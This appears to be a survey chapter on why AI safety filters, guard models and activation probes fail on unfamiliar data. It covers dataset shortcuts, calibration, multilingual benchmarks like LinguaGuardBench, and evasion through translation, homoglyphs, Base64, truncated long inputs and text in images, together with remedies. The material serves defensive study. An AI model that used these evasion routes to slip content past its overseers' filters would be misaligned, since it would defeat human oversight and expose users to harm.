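Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept less than half its weight. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 30% reduces the Llama figure to 14%, and raising it to 70% increases the figure to 56%. Deleting the Llama shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

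In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether probes react to style. Their probes were over 98% accurate on ordinary tests. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests from two of the datasets to change their form, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes' results evidently depended more on a request's form than on its content. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so shortcuts were easy to learn. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets, lost much less accuracy on new data, which suggests that variety helps.

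Standard remedies did little for what remained. Fomin tried seven, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe so that a second classifier could not tell which dataset a prompt came from. The best gained 0.7 points. Another removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Recall rose by 21 points on one set of injections and fell by 34 on another. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source and its harmfulness seems to overlap, so removing one damages the other. Fomin tuned these remedies only moderately, so better versions may exist. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which improved probe design considerably, also concludes that data unlike the training data remains a difficult problem, both for probes and for classifiers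 built from language models.

### Ten guard models on public and unseen prompts

Developers rarely publish all of a guard model's training data, so outsiders can't retrain the model without one dataset, but they can test it on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as research or a company security review. Every guard that Young compared was less accurate on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, which also did very well in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%.

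These accuracies are misleading, though, because the two sets have different mixtures. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and only 10 harmless ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets credit for the 500 harmless prompts in the first set and almost none in the second. Young's published totals make it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts each guard caught:

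| Guard model | Reported accuracy (public → new) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

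The three best guards did perform worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3, however, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one, so its reported loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts in each set.

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public test prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit, and it is debatable whether some of them should be blocked. One asks how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another is from a customer who wants a late refund after a death in the family. A guard that allows these may be applying a sensible policy. The figures therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar prompts, harder prompts and disputed labels, and 145 prompts are too few to separate them.

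A filter's score can also drop on new data because the filter was never meant to catch what that data contains. The company ProtectAI built a detector for prompt injections. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that it had a perfect F1 score on one benchmark and zero on another, where the harmful prompts are plain harmful requests. *GuardNet* treats the drop as a failure to generalise, but it reflects a category the detector wasn't built to cover more than a learned shortcut.

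### Changes in wording

A guard model's verdict depends partly on the instructions it is given. Young ran five guards with seven instruction templates, most of them written for other guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, while the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% and was highest with a template written for another company's guard. Young proposes that stability across templates may indicate how well a guard handles new prompts, but Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five and had the largest drop on new prompts.

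General-purpose models used as judges are at least as sensitive. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B judge caught from 11% to 93% of indirect prompt injections, depending on which of four versions of the instructions it was given. The version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. An operator who changes a judge's instructions therefore needs to test the judge again.

Two guards in Young's study sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful text the guards were supposed to detect, including a complete fake news article. Young attributes this to both guards having started out as general assistants, with some prompts bringing back the earlier behaviour. The percentages come from an automatic search for long, conversational responses,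 and Young checked only a sample of them. In most products the user would never see this text, because the guard's output goes to software that checks it for a verdict. The more likely danger is that the software finds no verdict and lets the request through. An operator can prevent this by blocking any request for which the software can't read a verdict.

Rewording a text can also change a filter's rating, even when nobody is trying to get past the filter. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and ran the originals and paraphrases through six guards. Of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that the guard rated safe. Confident "safe" ratings flipped less than 1% of the time.

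Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which reduced flips by 45% to 81%. The benefit carried over only partly to styles outside the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. In these styles, the larger Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian models flipped fewer of their confident "unsafe" ratings but more of their confident "safe" ones. For Granite Guardian, the share of confident "safe" ratings that flipped rose from 19% to 27%.

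### Thresholds and confidence on changed data

A threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on one set of harmless prompts may not do so on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless messages from real chatbot users, depending on the language model it was used with.

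Setting the thresholds on real messages brought false alarms back under control, but some types of attack then went largely undetected, even where the AUC was high. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too many harmless prompts, while a deployed filter typically uses just one. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall separately for each type of attack, at a fixed and low false-positive rate. In Fomin's data, no single threshold suited every dataset, since the best one ranged from 0.01 on some to 0.73 on another.

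Changed data also makes a filter's confidence less reliable. A filter is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are harmful. An operator could then send the doubtful cases to a slower filter and trust the rest. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors with thresholds fixed on one clean dataset. On other data, the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors rated the missed attacks as at least 99% likely to be safe, on average. A second filter that checks only doubtful cases would not receive most of those attacks.

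A low overall calibration error can hide large errors on attacks. On one prompt-injection test set, a version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of only 0.06, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. Only 60 of the 838 items were attacks, so a detector that scored everything close to zero would have had an overall error of about 0.07.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the first Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which chatbot had written the answers. The best of three standard corrections reduced the average error only from 31.7% to 28.6%.

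### Guards that reconstruct the text

A guard might rely less on shortcuts if it had to account for the whole text instead of predicting a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built such a guard, LLaDA-Guard, from a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and estimates how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is the difference:

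s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe).

The guard flags the text if the score s is above zero. Every word can affect the score, so a single alarming phrase should count for less. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes the general case for this approach and cites theoretical work on why ordinary classifiers pick up misleading features even when they predict the label less reliably than the real ones.

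On datasets it was not trained on, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. Its average calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.095 for Llama Guard 3. It also passed 88% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 95% for Llama Guard 3, though Llama Guard 3 was worse at detecting harm. So the new guard is about as accurate as the best existing ones, and its confidence better predicts whether it is right.

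It is less certain that reconstruction is responsible for this. Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict the verdict directly, and its F1 was about four points lower on average. But they had trained the model to reconstruct text, which put it at a disadvantage when predicting verdicts. A fairer comparison would use a second copy trained to predict verdicts.

The tests covered only English text with two labels, and none involved a custom policy. By default, LLaDA-Guard makes six reconstruction estimates per text, whereas an ordinary guard typically needs one pass through the model. Lek and colleagues also say their results don't guarantee good performance on every kind of changed data or against attackers who adapt.

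### Ordinary change and deliberate attack

Prompts change in ordinary ways when a product gains new users or people start to write differently. These new prompts aren't chosen to evade the filter, so its average miss rate is a reasonable guide to what will get through. A deliberate attacker, however, can keep trying until something passes. A filter that misses 5% of unfamiliar attacks may be good enough for ordinary traffic, but a persistent attacker needs only one prompt from that 5%. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out results measure only the ordinary kind of change, and that a filter with a small gap may still be easy to evade on purpose.

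Ordinary change is easier to prepare for, because the operator can collect examples of it. The film magazine could add harmless posts from the fan forum and spoilers from polished reviews to its training data, so that tone no longer predicts the label. It could then test the filter on text from a website not used in training, and set the threshold using questions from its own readers.

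## The same request in another language

The film magazine's spoiler filter was trained on English texts. If the magazine launches a Turkish edition, its readers' questions will differ from anything in the training data, and the filter may miss spoilers that it would catch in English. Anyone trying to get past the filter can also translate a request in seconds.

### Why a verdict can depend on language

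Most of the labelled examples used to train filters are in English. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that guard models inherit some ability in other languages from their underlying language models, but that mostly English safety data limits how well they use it. A guard may therefore understand a Turkish sentence and still misjudge whether it is harmful, because its training included few labelled examples in Turkish.

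Tokenisation probably adds to the problem. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and common English words usually get a token each. Words in a rarer language break into more pieces, so the model has to work out their meaning from pieces it has seldom seen together. None of the studies below measures this effect separately.

A third cause is the language of the policy. Many guards read their instructions in English even when the conversation is in another language. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested whether this matters. They started from questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a short local policy, and other models wrote conversations that kept to the policy or broke it. Google Translate then put both into ten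 African languages. These are the F1 scores for five of the guards, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Guard | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Conversation and policy in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
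| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Translating the policy helped DynaGuard and badly hurt the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, so there is no general rule about which language the policy should be in. Poor translations may explain some of the losses, but a small test with human-checked translations also found an effect. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026) had three guards judge chatbots' answers to asylum seekers' questions under the same policy in English and in Farsi. Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, used as a judge, switched between pass and fail in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores hardly changed, but nearly all of them were high.

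A filter may also cover fewer languages than the model it protects. NVIDIA's guard covers nine languages and PolyGuard covers 17, but a large assistant can converse in many more, so it may understand a harmful request that its filter can't judge. When the assistant is also weak in the language, that weakness offers some accidental protection, which will disappear as models learn the language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *AfriGuard* that models often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages because their answers were too garbled to be useful, not because they refused.

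Early studies tested the models' own refusals. In 2023, researchers translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. That pattern no longer holds for every model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five companies and found that 22 of them, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, gave harmful answers most often in English. A model's refusals and its filters may therefore be weakest in different languages, so an operator has to test them separately.

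### LinguaGuardBench

If a filter does worse on a Turkish test than on an English one, the Turkish test may simply be harder. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark called LinguaGuardBench. It tests guards that decide whether to block each tool call an agent proposes, based on the user's instruction, what the agent has done so far and the proposed call itself.

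The benchmark has 1,220 such steps, of which 352 are unsafe. They come from 589 recorded agent runs on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, which share 58 different user instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the instruction, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They kept the action, the agent's earlier reasoning and the correct verdict the same, so if a guard changes its verdict, the cause must be the language of the instruction or random variation.

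To measure the random variation, they used a placebo, a copy of the English instruction with only its spacing changed. A guard's flip rate is the share of its verdicts that differ from those on the original English. The placebo-adjusted flip rate subtracts the flips that occur anyway:

adjusted flip rate = flip rate under translation − flip rate under the placebo.

For example, GLM 5.2 changed 6.6% of its verdicts when the instruction was in German and 6.1% under the placebo. Subtracting the placebo rate leaves an adjusted rate of 0.5 points, so little of the change is attributable to the language. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% on Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, for an adjusted rate of 10.5 points.

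The 19 guards ranged from small open models to frontier models, and four were built specifically to judge agents' actions. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters with usable results, the average adjusted flip rate rose as the language became rarer in training data, from 1.5 points on French to 2.1 on German, 3.1 on Turkish, 4.2 on Swahili and 4.4 on Amharic. Of these, the four purpose-built guards were the most sensitive, averaging more than 6 points on Swahili and Amharic. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B accounted for nearly half of the other five guards' Amharic average, but the average for the remaining four still rose from about 1 point on French to 1.9 on Amharic.

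Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded the English instructions in six ways, including typos, a terse version, a very polite one and a human paraphrase. Rewording raised no general-purpose guard's flip rate more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. ShieldAgent's rose 3.5 points with rewording and 7.7 with translation. The language of the instructions evidently affected the guards more than the choice of words did.

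A flip can make a guard better or worse. This table shows how translation changed the two error rates of six guards, in percentage points:

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked in English | Change in German / Turkish / Amharic | Attacks caught in English | Change in German / Turkish / Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 / +4.1 / +5.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 / +0.3 / +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 / +2.0 / +2.8 | 100% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
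| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 / −0.6 / −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.1 / −4.3 / −7.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +3.6 / +2.8 / +1.8 | 89.2% | −2.6 / −3.1 / +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 / −3.8 / −3.8 | 91.8% | −0.9 / −1.4 / +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Mid-sized open guards tended to block more harmless steps, while every statistically significant drop in recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught just over half of the attacks in English and fewer than half with Amharic instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the link with size a tendency, and ShieldAgent is an exception because its error rates improved. The differences may also be due to how strict the guards were in English rather than to their size. Gemma 4 12B caught every attack in English while blocking 30% of harmless steps, so it could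 have become somewhat less strict without missing any attacks.

Changing the language of the request barely affected the frontier guards. Claude Sonnet 5's adjusted flip rate was at most 1.1 points in the three languages it was tested on, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a small drop in false alarms on French. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change a single verdict, but this is weaker evidence of language skill than it looks, because a control version that never saw the user's instruction gave the same verdict as the full version on all 3,660 comparisons. The agent's history was enough for Gemini to reach its verdicts. A guard that ignores the instruction is unaffected by its language, but it also can't distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one the agent decided on alone.

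### Why the flips cluster

The average flip rates hide large changes on a few instructions. With Turkish instructions, TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts, but on the 26 steps that followed one request for a hotel in Paris, the share it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Those steps are about 2% of the benchmark and produced nearly a fifth of TS-Guard's Turkish flips. Every step in a run comes with the same instruction, so a guard that misreads it can make errors on many steps. The instructions with large changes were often long requests that list several tasks. On one such request in Swahili, the share TS-Guard blocked fell instead, from 92% to 33%.

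Flips also depended on whether the agent had repeated the request. In about 60% of steps, the agent's earlier reasoning or actions restate most of the English instruction. TS-Guard flipped more on those steps, with an adjusted flip rate of 4.1 points compared with 2.4 on the rest, and Nemotron Nano 9B and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had expected fewer flips there, because the guard could still read the request in English. A likely reason for the increase is that the guard treats the mismatch between the Turkish instruction and its English version as a sign that something is wrong. Several of the guards that over-blocked, such as Nemotron 3.5, flipped more where the agent had not restated the request, possibly because they treated the foreign language itself as suspicious. Both explanations came after the results, and the experiment didn't test them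 directly.

The mismatch is partly a product of the design, because the recorded agents were answering English instructions. An agent with a Turkish user might reason in Turkish, which would remove the mismatch. The design also can't separate the effect of a language's rarity from that of its script, because Amharic is the only one of the five that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. Nobody on the team reads Amharic or Swahili, so they relied on other models to check those translations. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 589 runs as independent when only 58 instructions were translated.

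LinguaGuardBench also does not show whether a filter recognises harmful text in another language, because it kept the proposed actions and the attacks in their original form. Measuring this in content filters requires a different test.

### Content filters and mixed-language text

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open filters on hate speech tests in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful examples contained no slurs or swearing. The harmless ones looked similar to hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The results for two guard models show how differently the languages fared:

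| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged / hateful missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hateful missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% / 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% / 0.7% | 0.87 |
| German | 31.0% / 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% / 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% / 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% / 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% / 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% / 40.0% | 0.54 |

Qwen3Guard's developer lists 119 supported languages, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi the model did little better than chance at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones. It raised the fewest false alarms in romanised Hindi, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but in romanised Hindi it stayed at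 0.54.

The guards were built to check requests to an AI, not social media posts, so the absolute error rates may not carry over to a chatbot. The three researchers work for or advise a company that sells a rival approach to detection, though they ran public models on public data and released the code.

Tests closer to chatbot use also find gaps, but their sizes vary widely. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 83% on the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, and 67% on the other languages. The open guard MD Judge fell from 91% to 38%, but Google's moderation service lost only about 2 points. Guards typically fail by missing harmful content. In a multilingual toxicity test in *SingGuard* (2026), about 95% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged were toxic, but it caught only 29% of the toxic prompts. Azime and colleagues had the language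 model Grok 3 write prompts about local situations for each of ten African languages, and native speakers labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guards they tested had an F1 of 53% or less in the African languages, close to what random guessing would give.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. On a set of mixed-language requests, Kumar and colleagues found that OpenAI's F1 was 74, down from 83 on the English versions, and MD Judge's was 50, down from 91. Llama Guard 3 stayed at 80. Mixed text isn't always harder to filter than fully translated text. On another dataset, every filter but Google's did better on mixed text, perhaps because some English remained for the filter to recognise. More recent guards still score lower on mixed-language requests. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.56 for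 Qwen3Guard 8B on these requests, compared with 0.77 on MultiJail.

Most of these benchmarks are translations from English, so they may miss local expressions and rules. Zhao and colleagues instead generated test requests directly in each language from regional AI rules. Qwen3Guard 8B, which didn't have the local rules, caught 44% of the plain violations and only 4% of those phrased as official or professional enquiries. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had the rules and caught 94% and 72%, so much of Qwen3Guard's low recall probably came from missing categories rather than from language.

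### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to translate everything into English before filtering, which lets the operator keep a good English filter. Azime and colleagues' results suggest that good filters would benefit most, since the models best at spotting unsafe requests often had the largest gap between English and the African languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translation only as a possible remedy for guards that over-block, and they tested no remedies.

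Translation is also least reliable in the languages where filters most need it. In Abdullahi and colleagues' study, an automatic check gave Google's Swahili policies an average score of 93 out of 100, its Igbo ones 43 and its Tumbuka ones zero. In LinguaGuardBench, one Amharic translation turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner", and a similarly small error could change what a user had authorised. Translation also adds a model call to every message, which increases cost and delay.

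Multilingual training avoids the extra step. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, about three-quarters of them machine translations and most of the rest real chatbot conversations. Its F1 on the non-English part of MultiJail was 86, well above OpenAI's 67. Azime and colleagues' small guards, trained on African languages, competed with models up to 30 times their size. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of about 0.88 across 11 languages for a guard trained on Indian languages, with little variation between languages. But training on a language doesn't guarantee that a guard will work well in it. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, PolyGuard did worst in Arabic and Hindi, which are both among its 17 training languages. One possible reason for the Hindi result is that the test used Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online.

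For languages with almost no safety data, developers can train on related ones. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups, trains a classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each group (13 in all), and relies on that training to carry over to the rest. This takes much less work than collecting data in 100 languages, but each language left out of training still needs its own test.

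A separate threshold for each language is the cheapest option. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) sets one for detectors of AI-written text, and the method works for any filter that gives a score. The operator chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, collects harmless texts in language L, and sets

threshold_L = the (1 − α) quantile of the filter's scores on those texts.

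With α at 1%, for example, 99% of the harmless Turkish texts would score at or below the Turkish threshold. Using a separate threshold for each language corrects for scores that run higher in some languages than in others. One toxicity classifier in Sabadin and colleagues' test typically gave harmless texts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful texts in French and 25% in Portuguese. It also flagged more of the harmless texts in Portuguese than in French.

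Changing the threshold won't fix a filter that can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. That classifier's AUC was 0.53 in French, so lowering the French threshold would catch more hate speech mainly by flagging more text of every kind. Before adjusting its threshold, the film magazine should check whether Turkish spoilers score higher than harmless Turkish questions. If they don't, the magazine needs Turkish training data or a translator.

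Comparing a filter's error rates across languages requires many texts in each language. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, tests of 100 texts each would show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages by chance. An operator needs about 200 texts per language to reliably detect that one language is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. The operator also needs software that identifies the language of each message, and a rule for messages that mix languages.

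## The same content in another encoding, file or medium

A translated request still reaches the filter as text, but a request can also include an image. A reader of the film magazine could photograph a printed page that gives away an ending, upload the photo and ask the assistant for a summary. If the magazine's filter handles only text, it passes the typed request without checking the photo, and the model reads the whole page.

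Unusual characters, encodings, long documents, attached files, images and speech can all get content past a filter because the filter and the model don't read the same thing. Some of the content may never reach the filter, or it may arrive in a form that the model can interpret and the filter can't. The usual remedy is to convert the input into a form the filter can interpret.

### Characters and tokens

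Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter have different numbers, so a word that mixes the two looks normal but doesn't match the same word on a banned list. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such look-alike characters distort text collections, calls them homoglyphs. Invisible characters can also split a word without readers noticing.

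In these cases the filter and the model receive the same characters but may interpret them differently. To a small classifier trained on ordinary spelling, an altered word is an unfamiliar series of tokens. The model behind it is usually much larger and can often work out the intended word.

The remedy is normalisation, which converts the variants of a character to one standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as a single character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian fonts. The normalisation forms NFC and NFD apply only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD apply both. None of the four changes a Cyrillic letter into its Latin look-alike, because Unicode treats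 the two as different letters.

A filter therefore needs its own table of look-alike characters. The detector of AI-written text described in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) applies such a table first, then simplifies quotation marks, dashes and fractions, strips accents and similar marks, deletes invisible formatting characters and reduces repeated spaces to one. These steps take almost no computing time.

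The detector worked better when its developers normalised only the text it was checking, because normalising the training data had removed the altered examples it could learn from. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, took a similar approach with a Polish safety classifier. They added typos, look-alike characters and changed accents to the training texts, then normalised incoming text. The normalisation step needed no retraining, reduced the number of changed verdicts by about two-thirds and recovered 6.9 points of average F1 on altered text.

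Normalisation can also damage ordinary text. Without accents, the French words for fishing ("pêche") and sin ("péché") become identical. A table that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes turns normal Russian into a mixture of alphabets, and removing invisible characters can misspell Persian words, because correct Persian spelling uses some of them. An operator with users in many languages could run the filter on both the original and the normalised text, and flag the message if either score is above the threshold. This doubles the number of checks and can add false alarms but not remove any.

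### Encoded text

Base64 is a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, and email programs use it for attachments. To a person, the result looks like a random string of letters and digits. Large models are trained on a great deal of Base64 and can often read it, but a filter may not recognize what it contains.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts jailbreaks into types to help detect them, attributes the weakness to safety training that uses mostly plain text. An encoded request is therefore very different from anything the model has learned to refuse. The same applies to a guard model trained on plain text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes the effect in a filter that first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Encoded prompts have embeddings similar to those of harmless prompts, so the filter can't detect them reliably.

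Reflex-Guard therefore looks for encoded passages, decodes them and labels the result as decoded before classifying it. Deciding what to decode is the hard part, because Base64 uses the whole Latin alphabet and even the word "film" is valid Base64. A decoder has to try likely passages and keep only the results that make sense. Blocking everything that looks encoded would be simpler, but it would also block the encoded images and data that programmers routinely paste into coding assistants.

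A decoder also covers only the encodings its developer thought of. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents that make payments. Without a decoding step, its input scanner caught look-alike letters, invisible characters, wide letters and text in six languages other than English. It missed instructions in Base64 and URL encoding, and only partly caught identifiers split across several form fields. Closing those gaps requires two decoders and a step that rejoins the fields.

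If text has been encoded more than once, decoding it once isn't enough. The scanner's developers suggest decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it after every pass, but they had not tested this. An operator would also need to limit the number of passes and the size of the decoded text, since a small compressed file can expand into an enormous one. The operator would then need to decide whether to block whatever exceeds those limits.

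A guard may miss an encoded message because it can't decode it, or it may decode the message and still not flag it. To tell these failures apart, *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) asks the general model from which a guard was built to write out the decoded text. If the model can't, the guard probably needs a decoder, and if it can, the guard more likely needs training on encoded examples. A response can match 90% of the original characters and still leave out the harmful part, because the surrounding words are the same in every test prompt, so the study also checks how many of the important words the response contains. The measurement was usable on only three encodings for Llama Guard 3 and four for WildGuard, so it can't show which failure occurred on the others.

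Probes can work without a separate decoder because they read the model's activations after the model has begun to interpret the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested this with versions of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to read five simple ciphers. Once a model had learned a cipher, a probe could detect harmful content written in it without being retrained. To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations.

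Models can also encode their answers. An output filter can decode many of these answers without seeing the request, as Cunningham and colleagues point out for Base64, but some disguised answers make sense only when read with the request.

### Long inputs and attached files

A filter often has a much shorter input limit than the model it protects. Górski and colleagues compared several Polish language models as the basis for their classifier and trained most of them on inputs of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words in English. If a text is longer, the software may cut off the rest. Suppose a reader of the film magazine pastes in a 5,000-word review that reveals the ending in its last paragraph. A filter that cuts the text off at 512 tokens would check only about the first 8% and miss the spoiler, while the model would receive the whole review.

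One remedy is to divide the text into overlapping windows and check each of them. With 512-token windows that overlap by 64 tokens, the review needs about 15 checks instead of one. The extra checks also produce more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with at least one flag among k windows is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

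With f at 1% and 15 windows, the filter would flag 14% of harmless reviews. To bring the share flagged back to 1%, the operator would have to cut f to about 0.07%, which would lower recall. Windows from the same document resemble each other, so the real figure is probably below 14%, but longer documents will still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

Splitting text into windows can also separate sentences that are harmful only together. A guard model with a longer input limit avoids this but costs more per check. The cheapest remedy is to limit the assistant's input to what the filter can read, but an assistant that accepts only short documents is less useful.

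Attached files add another difference because software has to extract their text before the filter or the model can read it. If the two use separate extraction tools, one may include a document's comments, speaker notes or hidden cells while the other leaves them out. Web pages have the same problem. The payment scanner caught instructions in the comments of a page's code, which an agent reading the code would see but a person viewing the page wouldn't.

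An operator can close this gap by extracting the text once and sending the same result to the filter and the model. This adds no work for the system, but the operator must control how the model receives files. The extraction can also fail. For example, a scanned contract is stored as images, so a tool may extract no text from it, and any filter will pass an empty result. If a file is damaged, locked or apparently empty, the safer default is to withhold it from the model until another tool has read it.

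### Text in images, speech and video

A text filter can't read the words in a photograph of a magazine page, but a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can. The operator can run text recognition on the picture and pass the result to the existing filter. This adds a step but keeps a well-tested filter in use. Text recognition is less reliable on handwriting, decorative lettering and poor photographs, and it discards everything in the picture except the words.

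A multimodal guard processes the image directly, so it can also assess what the words and image mean together. A harmless caption can become an insult under a particular person's photograph. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a combined check like this for image-editing requests. The monitor that processes the image and the request is a reasoning model, so each check takes considerably more compute than running a small classifier.

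Generated images can contain text too, so they can carry information that a filter would have blocked in a written answer. To test how much they could convey, OpenAI gave its new image models questions from its biology and cybersecurity tests and had them draw their reasoning and final answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" level of capability. OpenAI still applies a version of its biology policy to every image that users upload or the models generate. It says the image monitor's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text monitors, but gives no figures.

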